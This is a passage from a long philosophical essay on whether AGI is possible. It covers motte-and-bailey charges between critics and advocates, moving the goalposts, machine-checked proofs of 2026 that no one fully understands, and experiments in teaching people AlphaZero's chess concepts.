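The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu defended a version of the strong conclusion in his online magazine, The Hinternet (2025). He argued that AGI is something humans "could never hope to have", and that anyone who announced its arrival would be making an arbitrary decision. He used ChatGPT's definition of AGI as a system "capable of performing any intellectual task that a human can do".

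His main example was Karakalpak, a Turkic language that about 870,000 people speak in a province of Uzbekistan. ChatGPT was bad at it in March 2025. Smith-Ruiu expected that to change by 2027, but there would still be villages whose speech lies somewhere between Karakalpak and its neighbours, and households with words of their own. He imagined five-year-old twins who call cows "bows" because they enjoy the look on their mother's face. Humans can do what the twins are doing, so a machine that can't hasn't met the definition.

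A reader, Ethan McCoy Rogers, replied in the comments on The Hinternet that the argument relies on an ambiguity in "a human". Smith-Ruiu had taken it to mean every human in the world, a standard no person would meet, since nobody speaks every language. Rogers took it to mean a single, reasonably educated human, and he pointed out that a machine with that person's abilities would be revolutionary even if it spoke only English.

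Smith-Ruiu denied the charge and asked what would happen if the particular human spoke only Karakalpak. Rogers guessed that market demand would decide, so the human used as the model would probably be an office worker who spoke a major language. Smith-Ruiu eventually said he was "just deploring" a situation in which the interests of venture capitalists determine how people think about what human beings do. This looks like a retreat, because it's much easier to deplore the influence of investors than to prove that AGI is impossible.

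Smith-Ruiu then wrote a second essay for The Hinternet that conceded much more. He accepted that defenders of AGI mean a system that could in principle *learn* any intellectual task a human could do, so it wouldn't have to know Karakalpak already. He also admitted that he had let the word "intellectual" drop out of the definition partway through his argument, which had allowed him to use the twins' joke as a counterexample. With these corrections, little remains of the argument for impossibility, because a machine that learned the twins' word on hearing it would have done what the new definition requires. Even the first essay had allowed one exception to "never". He thought AGI would be possible, though horrible, if surveillance and brain implants let an AI follow every private game as it began.

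When challenged about the missing word "intellectual", he wrote that he could "only double down". But the claim he repeated was about people. He argued that they mostly don't want to perform intellectual tasks, and instead want to make a name for themselves, find sex, or prove a cruel stepfather wrong. All of that could be true even if intelligent machines were common. He had also said in the first essay that he was less concerned about people overestimating machines than about their underestimating what humans do.

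Smith-Ruiu would have done better to say plainly that his original claim was wrong than to accuse AGI's defenders of equivocating. But the second essay doesn't return to the claim that AGI is impossible, so the third step of the test is missing. He revised his view, somewhat reluctantly, in response to good objections.

### The same charge against AGI's advocates

The writer Venkatesh Rao had already made this charge against believers in AGI. In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Rao (2021) called AGI a leap of faith that "a series of mottes will converge to a bailey". He said its believers disguise this leap by accusing sceptics of moving the goalposts, and compared them to people who think that improving airplanes will eventually produce a time machine.

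Rao uses "motte" and "bailey" differently from Shackel. In Rao's version, the mottes seem to be the narrow systems that people can build, and the bailey is the AGI that these systems are supposed to lead to. Someone who sees a good translation program and predicts AGI may be making a bad forecast, but she isn't retreating to a weaker claim. Rao also doesn't quote anyone who makes the bold claim, retreats from it and then returns to it, so there is no example to test.

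A hostile reader could use his own posts to make the same accusation against him, but the posts show no sign that a critic had pressed him, so by this test he did not retreat either. He wrote that "there is no AI alignment problem", alignment being the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Later in the thread, he made the much weaker claim that the ethics of AI is important but that he had found nothing in it both important and new.

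Rao's suspicion fits the word "singularity" better than it fits AGI. In one of Alexander's examples, believers define the singularity as a time when technology is too different to imagine, which hardly anyone would rule out, and then use the word for a specific scenario in which machines rapidly make themselves more intelligent. In 2026, Hassabis told an audience that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and in July Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Riemer and Peter think Altman is wrong. If he answered them by saying that he only meant technology was getting strange, and later went back to implying that machines were improving themselves out of control, he would fail the test. But one remark from each man isn't enough to show that either of them switches between the two meanings.

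There is a similar temptation with "AGI", because some definitions are much stronger than others. In *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, written for IBM, Bergmann and Downie (2024) define it as matching or exceeding human cognitive abilities "across any task". RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026) gives a looser definition, under which AGI need only handle most economically valuable tasks. It reports that commenters on X decided in the last days of 2025 that AGI had arrived, after updates to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, enabled it to do complex work with far less supervision. A few days later, Sloan (2026) announced in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that "generality has been achieved".

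Suppose an economy consists of 1,000 equally valuable kinds of paid mental work, and a machine outperforms people at 600 of them. The machine is an AGI under the looser definition. To meet the stricter one, it would still have to master the other 400, as well as everything people do without pay, such as settling a quarrel between children. Suppose also that a company's founder promises investors a machine that can do anything a person can. When a sceptic lists the 400 failures, the founder replies that AGI only means doing most paid work, but he repeats his original promise at the next investor meeting.

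Making a strong claim and retreating to a weaker one when challenged is a motte and bailey, and it would be surprising if no one had ever done it. But the people quoted here each used one definition or offered one opinion, and none is on record making that switch. The charge against AGI's advocates is no better supported than the one against its critics.

### Moving the goalposts

Advocates of AGI complain that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. A reader of The Hinternet predicted that machines would pass one milestone after another while "the nay-sayers" insisted each time that this was not yet AGI. A commenter on The Hinternet's second essay added that critics can always include "something ineffable" in the definition of intelligence to exclude machines.

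A critic might say that no machine will ever beat a chess champion and, once one has, that no machine will ever write a good essay. She has moved the goalposts by permanently replacing her original claim with one that is just as bold, whereas someone using a motte and bailey would return to the original claim.

A critic is sometimes right to change the standard after a machine meets it. If she chose chess because she thought only a mind with broad understanding could play it well, then a program that wins by searching through moves and can do nothing else shows that chess was a bad test. But she would be wrong to change the standard if she had promised that chess would settle the matter and couldn't explain why it hadn't.

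Advocates change their standards too. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, said in 2026 that if someone had shown him today's models seven years earlier, he would probably have called them AGI. The Decoder reports that he now thinks they cannot learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. By his own account, Vinyals has changed his standard, but he did so openly and said what was missing. Critics who do the same deserve the same tolerance.

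Critics can't as easily change a test they named in advance. LeCun named his four obstacles in 2024, so if machines overcome all of them and he adds a fifth without explaining why the first four weren't enough, the complaint that he has retreated will be justified. Smith-Ruiu's first essay is more open to that complaint, because there will always be another household with another private word. One of his readers posted a ChatGPT answer that makes this objection with a good example. According to that answer, a machine could solve quantum gravity and still not be an AGI on Smith-Ruiu's definition, because it couldn't juggle knives while reciting Virgil.

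### Critics who disagree with each other

As a group, critics of AGI make both bold and modest claims. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no machine will ever match human intelligence. LeCun expects machines to surpass it, and Pinker finds the concept of general intelligence meaningless. Someone who argues with all of them might hear a strong claim from one and a weaker claim from another, and conclude that critics keep changing their position, even though each may have been consistent. Landgrebe and Smith haven't retreated to LeCun's position, which contradicts their own.

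Shackel thinks one can sometimes bring the charge against a group. If people declare that they share a doctrine, some of them may make its bold claims and rely on others to defend its modest ones. His target is the doctrine, so it doesn't matter that different people make the two kinds of claim. But they must all accept the doctrine, and LeCun shares none with Landgrebe and Smith on whether machines can equal humans. Sloan thinks AGI has arrived and IBM's writers call it hypothetical, but this disagreement doesn't show that either is being evasive.

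Treating the critics as one group leads to the opposite mistake, which Alexander calls weak-manning: attacking a real but unrepresentative opponent because he is easier to refute. Someone who shows that machines could match humans, and thinks this answers LeCun, has weak-manned him. Alexander notes that the two sides can trade accusations endlessly, one complaining of a weak man and the other of a motte and bailey. He advises people to stop using the disputed word and say what they mean. If LeCun and Hassabis did this with "general", their main remaining disagreement would be about whether it matters that humans would fail at tasks nobody has ever wanted to do.

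## Whether a machine could know things that humans cannot

Nobody can give an example of an idea that humans cannot conceive, but a machine that had such an idea might convince people that they were missing something. It would also show that machines need not share the limits of human thought. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that no mathematician can yet explain. These proofs may not be examples of such an idea, because mathematicians might still find a way to explain them.

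The claim that a machine knows something humans cannot has at least three meanings. The machine may have established a truth that no human has the time or memory to check, as when a computer finds the trillionth digit of pi. It may have found an idea that humans lacked but can learn once someone explains it. Or it may have an idea that no human could learn. Only the third would help the argument from human limits, because humans can conceive of the other two.

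### What knowing requires

A true belief isn't always knowledge. Bertrand Russell described a man who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time. His belief is true and he has a fairly good reason for it, but he got lucky, so most philosophers deny that he knows the time. Some think he needs a better justification, while others, following Alvin Goldman, think he needs a reliable method, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs.

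Machines can meet the requirements of truth and reliability. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, judges positions more reliably than any human. Whether its judgments are also justified depends on whether it must be able to give reasons for them. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, whose surgeon has secretly put a device in his head that gives him correct beliefs about the temperature. Truetemp believes that it is 40 degrees but has no idea why he believes it. Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows the temperature, while someone who requires only reliability would say that he does. AlphaZero is much like Truetemp when it selects a move and can't explain why.

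It is harder to say whether a machine has beliefs. Dennett held that a system believes something if treating it as a believer is a good way to predict what it does. He quoted a programmer who complained that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This belief wasn't written in any line of the program's code, but anyone who attributed it to the program could predict its play. By this standard AlphaZero has beliefs and an encyclopedia doesn't, because it never acts on what is printed in it.

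Others reply that machines only store or predict. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to continue the islanders' conversations convincingly. One day an islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means. Their argument applies less to AlphaZero, which learned from the results of games it played rather than from what people wrote about chess.

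In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes models that make accurate predictions without necessarily explaining anything. When the discussion turns to machines that might understand more than people do, he asks whether a program that simulates fluid flow ever understood physics better than physicists. He leaves the question open, but notes that such a program relies on equations that people came up with. A newer model can learn from data without any equations, so nobody needs to have understood the phenomenon first.

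Someone who denies that machines have beliefs can still pursue most of the same questions by asking what information a machine reliably uses that people lack, rather than what it knows. This works well for unchecked truths, which people can examine, and for teachable ideas, which they can learn. It works less well for unlearnable ideas, because the machine's behaviour may be the only evidence that there is an idea at all.

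### Truths that nobody has time to check

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity". He defines a process as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if she doesn't know every step that matters to whether she should trust the result, and as *essentially* opaque if a creature of her kind could never know them all. A weather forecast is opaque even to a forecaster who wrote the program and understands every line of it, because the computer carries out far more calculations than she could follow in a lifetime.

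In 1976, mathematicians first had to face a proof that nobody could check entirely by hand. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly two thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then spent more than a thousand hours showing that none of these arrangements could occur in such a map.

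The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that accepting proofs that relied on a computer changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. He imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius named Simon. Simon's early proofs are ordinary, but later he announces that a proof is too long to write down and that he has verified it himself. The Martians accept this because Simon has always been right. Tymoczko thought that people who trusted the computer were in the Martians' position, because they relied on past experience with a source rather than on a proof they could check themselves.

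Some computer proofs are far longer. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c². Such a colouring is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, but not once 7,825 is included. For example, 625² + 7,800² = 7,825² and 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825². If 625 and 7,800 are both red while 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, then 7,825 can be neither colour. The computer showed that every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 leads to a conflict like this.

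There are about 10^2,355 ways to colour the numbers up to 7,825. Heule and his colleagues used symmetry and other shortcuts to reduce them to just under a trillion cases, and the resulting proof took up 200 terabytes. Someone who read 25 characters a second without sleeping would need about 250,000 years to read it. But anyone who can square a number can understand the theorem, and the method amounts to trying the cases and showing that each one fails. Nobody knows a short reason why the limit is 7,825, and there may not be one.

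### The computer-checked mathematics of 2026

A proof checker is more trustworthy than Tymoczko's Simon because people can inspect how it works. Most of this work uses the language Lean, in which an author writes a proof in enough detail for a program to check each step against fixed rules. One rule lets the author infer B from A and "if A, then B". The kernel, the part of Lean that applies the rules, is small. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel has versions in several programming languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another.

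A proof checker such as Lean can't verify that the author has stated the right theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove a conjecture about every whole number above 10 but accidentally types "above 10 and below 10". No such numbers exist, so Lean will accept a proof of any claim about them. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the question mathematicians were asking.

The results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 varied widely in how well established they were. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the company published 722 manuscripts, sorted into 372 groups of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the results, or about 156, came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had given its model roughly 4,000 problems, so the model produced a claimed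 result for fewer than one in ten. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, describes downloading all the Lean proofs and checking that they were internally consistent, "not that I understood any of them". That check doesn't show whether the statements match the original problems. The results without a Lean proof depend on ordinary refereeing, which is slow. One of these, OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, may already be useful. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said it had removed some technical difficulties from his own work. But according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), nobody had verified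 the proof by late November, and Kim wasn't sure that anyone understood it.

Even a proof that passes the checker can come with a misleading explanation. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, as a written paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two don't correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who studied the paper would not learn the proof that the computer checked.

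A later result shows how experts can accept a proof that they don't fully follow. On 26 October, OpenAI said that a model had solved half of another famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe forces between particles, rests on sound mathematics. The other half remains open. A committee of five outside physicists convened by OpenAI compared about a million lines of Lean code with the problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, its members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the accompanying 1,147-page proof.

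The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line, which implies that the count of prime numbers stays very close to a known formula. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. He claimed that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that he was joking and that the true figure was 60,000 (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

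Outsiders confirmed the proof within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that dozens of people compiled the code without errors. They compared its theorem with the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics, which experts had already examined. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been proved unable to accept a false one. This kind of check took much longer for the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved in 1976 and formally verified in 2005, as MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* notes.

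On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician released Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models pointed out problems in the draft within hours. People could read Masullo's proof, but the only one of the two they could trust so far was the one Alpöge had announced, which they could not read.

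### What a proof gives when nobody understands it

A checked proof gives mathematicians the truth of the theorem and of everything that follows from it. In 1976, Gary Miller devised a test that is certain to tell primes from other numbers if a more general form of the Riemann Hypothesis is true. The test puts a number n through a series of quick trials. Eric Bach later showed that, on the same assumption, any n that isn't prime must fail one of the first

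2(ln n)²

trials. For a number of 300 digits, that is fewer than a million. The computer checks covered the general form that Miller needs, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), so his test no longer depends on an unproved assumption. Mathematicians already had other tests that never fail, but many other theorems also begin by assuming the hypothesis, and those authors can now drop the assumption without understanding a line of Alpöge's code.

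McBurnett quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Knowing why would help people see which related statements are likely to be true and how to prove them. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to give more credit for digesting proofs and less for finding them first. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

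People can still know that the hypothesis is true, just as a schoolchild can know that clocks run slower near a heavy body because her teacher told her. They have good reason to trust the checkers, and better reason than the Martians have to trust Simon. So people can know the conclusion of the proof even if no one can follow its steps.

The proof is less opaque than the one about Pythagorean triples. At a line a minute for sixteen hours a day, one person could read its 17 million lines in about 48 years, and a thousand people sharing the work could finish in less than three weeks. None of them would understand the whole proof, but the obstacle would be its length.

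It isn't clear that Claude understands the whole either. Sixty thousand pages is probably more than the model can take in at once, and Alpöge worked with it for months. He credits it with particular ideas. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions one, a suggestion about how long to make a chain of steps called theta lifts, and adds that Alpöge admits to a limited mastery of some of the mathematics. Claude may therefore have been ahead of him on some points, but other mathematicians specialise in that area and can study what it did.

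### Ideas that people can learn from machines

Some of the year's machine-made proofs have already become easier to understand. OpenAI's October release included a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the Riemann Hypothesis. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that he had shortened the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. If he is right, a person could learn the central idea, but the detail in the machine's proof had obscured it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how researchers have also built on a disproof, found by an OpenAI model in May, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős.

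The most careful attempt to teach people a machine's ideas used chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, including Hassabis, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023; published in PNAS in 2025). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning a piece of information that contains nothing irrelevant and can be passed on to help someone else with a task.

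They first had to find concepts inside the program. Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers, z, which has 16,384 entries in the layer they mostly used. They assumed that a concept corresponds to another list of the same length, v. To measure how strongly a position shows the concept, they multiplied the matching entries of v and z and added the results, which is written v · z.

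AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, or lines, and picking the one it rates highest. The researchers looked for a v that gave higher scores to positions in the preferred line than to positions in the rejected ones. Suppose each list had only three entries, and the preferred line led to (2, 5, 1) while a rejected one led to (3, 1, 1). Then v = (0, 1, 0) gives scores of 5 and 1, so the second entry alone separates the two lines. The method favours a v like this one, with small entries and many zeros, because the aim is to isolate a single idea.

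Schut and colleagues tested the method on ideas that people had already labelled, such as standard openings and strategic themes. On positions held back for testing, the scores came out in the right order 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the set of labels. When they pushed AlphaZero's internal numbers towards a known concept, it also solved more puzzles about that concept. This is some evidence that the program uses what the lists represent and doesn't merely store it.

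To avoid simple ideas, the researchers used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then kept only the concepts that could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. For each concept, they picked a student version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating it. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

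To filter for novelty, the researchers compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with as many from games between strong humans. They put both sets through AlphaZero's network and counted the independent patterns in the numbers it produced. They found 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, although the positions were about equally varied. They kept a concept only if they could always reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns for AlphaZero's games than from those for the human games. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the earlier filter, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts.

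Four grandmasters then tried to learn some of the survivors: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next, they studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, without any explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles about the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study gives percentages without names, and these correspond to the following numbers of puzzles:

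| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, then to the good square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near Black's king, which several moves later let White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. Strong players already knew about provoking pawn advances and sacrificing queens, but a queen sacrifice for a lasting advantage with no immediate attack was unusual. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans for this concept before the lesson and two out of four afterwards.

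The teaching failed for another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. A grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that human players are used to prioritizing things like king safety, and that they may need more examples to learn this concept.

The results are encouraging but weak. The total rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, but the fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. Some of the student networks had studied random positions for comparison, but no grandmasters did, so the players may simply have got used to the kinds of moves AlphaZero plays. The later puzzles may also have been easier. The novelty filter has a different weakness, which is that it only tests whether an idea appears in human *games*. A grandmaster may understand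 a plan but avoid it because it is risky in a timed game against a human.

In 2018, Google researchers reported that a neural network could tell men's eyes from women's in photographs of the retina. Given one picture of each, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Eye doctors couldn't do this and didn't know what the network was using. Parsa Delavari and colleagues (2023) trained a similar network, studied which parts of the pictures affected its answers, and listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas. Five of these held up in two further sets of pictures. Men's retinas, for example, tended to have longer blood vessels with more branches. The researchers then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists, who had been guessing no better than chance and became much more accurate. The five differences may not account for everything the network does, but they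 explain part of its ability in terms of features a doctor can look for.

Professional Go players also seem to have learned from machines without special lessons. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of play improved noticeably after AlphaGo's victories in 2016, and that players tried more new moves. Some of this may be memorisation, since a player can copy a machine's opening without knowing why it works.

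### Ideas that no human could learn

Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp", but their experiment supports this only for the concepts they taught. They had discarded nearly all the others, and if AlphaZero had an idea that no human could learn, it might well have been among those. The discards aren't evidence that such ideas exist, though, because many were probably already familiar, or useful in only one position.

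To see what would count as evidence, suppose that a machine predicts earthquakes years ahead and that the best geologists have failed to learn how it does so.

The machine might be relying on a pattern, such as certain faint tremors in Japan that tend to come before large earthquakes there, without representing anything about why rocks slip. The geologists could test this by giving it data from a region with different rocks, or by asking what would happen if engineers pumped water into a fault, and then checking its predictions. If it failed as soon as the old pattern no longer applied, it would have had little more than a reliable way to predict earthquakes in Japan. Success would suggest that it had some model of what causes earthquakes.

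The model might just be too big for people to work through. Perhaps the machine tracks the strain at a billion points underground and applies a simple law to each. Students could learn the law in an afternoon and understand the method, but they could never carry it out, so each forecast would be an unchecked truth.

If the model turned out to be fairly small, the geologists might still not have had the right lesson. Suppose 3,000 of them take a course and none learns to make the predictions. If a share p of such people could learn from the course, the chance of no successes would be (1 − p)^3000. This falls below 5% once p is above about 0.1%, so the geologists can be fairly confident that hardly anyone like them would learn from this course. But the result doesn't rule out that a better course would work. Before 2023, eye doctors' failure to learn the differences between retinas would not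 have shown that the differences were unlearnable, however many doctors had tried, because nobody had yet told them where to look.

The case for an unlearnable idea would be stronger if people consistently failed to learn one specific part of the machine's model. The geologists might isolate that part and find that other machines, built in different ways, learned it from a few hundred examples, while people learned everything around it but never the part itself, whatever pictures, instruments or mathematics their teachers used. The case would be stronger still if psychologists had a theory of how humans form concepts that predicted this failure before anyone tried to teach the idea. People conclude that chimpanzees can't learn calculus partly because none has, but also because calculus depends on things, such as algebra, that chimpanzees never learn. McGinn tried to offer a theory of this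 sort for consciousness, but nobody has one good enough to rely on.

Deutsch would deny that such an idea could exist, because he thinks people can understand anything explicable. Another argument against it, close to Davidson's about untranslatable languages, is that nobody can credit a machine with an idea without saying what the idea is about, and anyone who can say this has begun to learn it. But the geologists could identify the idea by its effects, as "whatever part of the model makes the machine expect an earthquake in Chile". If they removed that part and the forecasts failed, they would have a reason to think it represented something, even if they never found out what.

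A third argument is that people can always write down everything inside a machine. The geologists could print out all the numbers in its network, so in a sense they would have its theory. At worst, they would be psychologically closed to it, able to state it but not to grasp it intuitively. This seems too generous to me, because having billions of numbers wouldn't enable the geologists to state a theory of earthquakes, just as having a map of someone's nerve cells wouldn't enable them to state her political opinions. Similarly, the clerk who followed the three-state table had every rule and still didn't know that he was dividing by three.

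The argument works much better for the mathematics of 2026. The Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis depends directly only on Mathlib, so any new notion it introduces must be defined, step by step, from notions that people wrote down and understand. Human mathematicians learn new notions in the same way. Some of the definitions may be too long for anyone to hold in mind, as the checkmate was for the child at the chessboard, but the code can't contain a concept that is impossible to state in human terms. The proof is therefore a poor candidate for an unlearnable idea, even though it is the most impressive proof that nobody understands.

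A network that learns directly from measurements has no such chain of definitions, so it is a better place to look for ideas that humans cannot learn. The record so far favours the view that people will catch up, since doctors learned to read the retina and grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's plans. But the record is short and biased towards success, because researchers publish the ideas they manage to explain. Nobody has yet found a machine with an idea that humans cannot learn, but the evidence does not rule one out.

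If the earthquake machine did know something that humans cannot, geologists could still, after enough correct forecasts, know from a new one that an earthquake was coming to Chile in a certain year, though they would never learn why. The people living there could then strengthen their houses.
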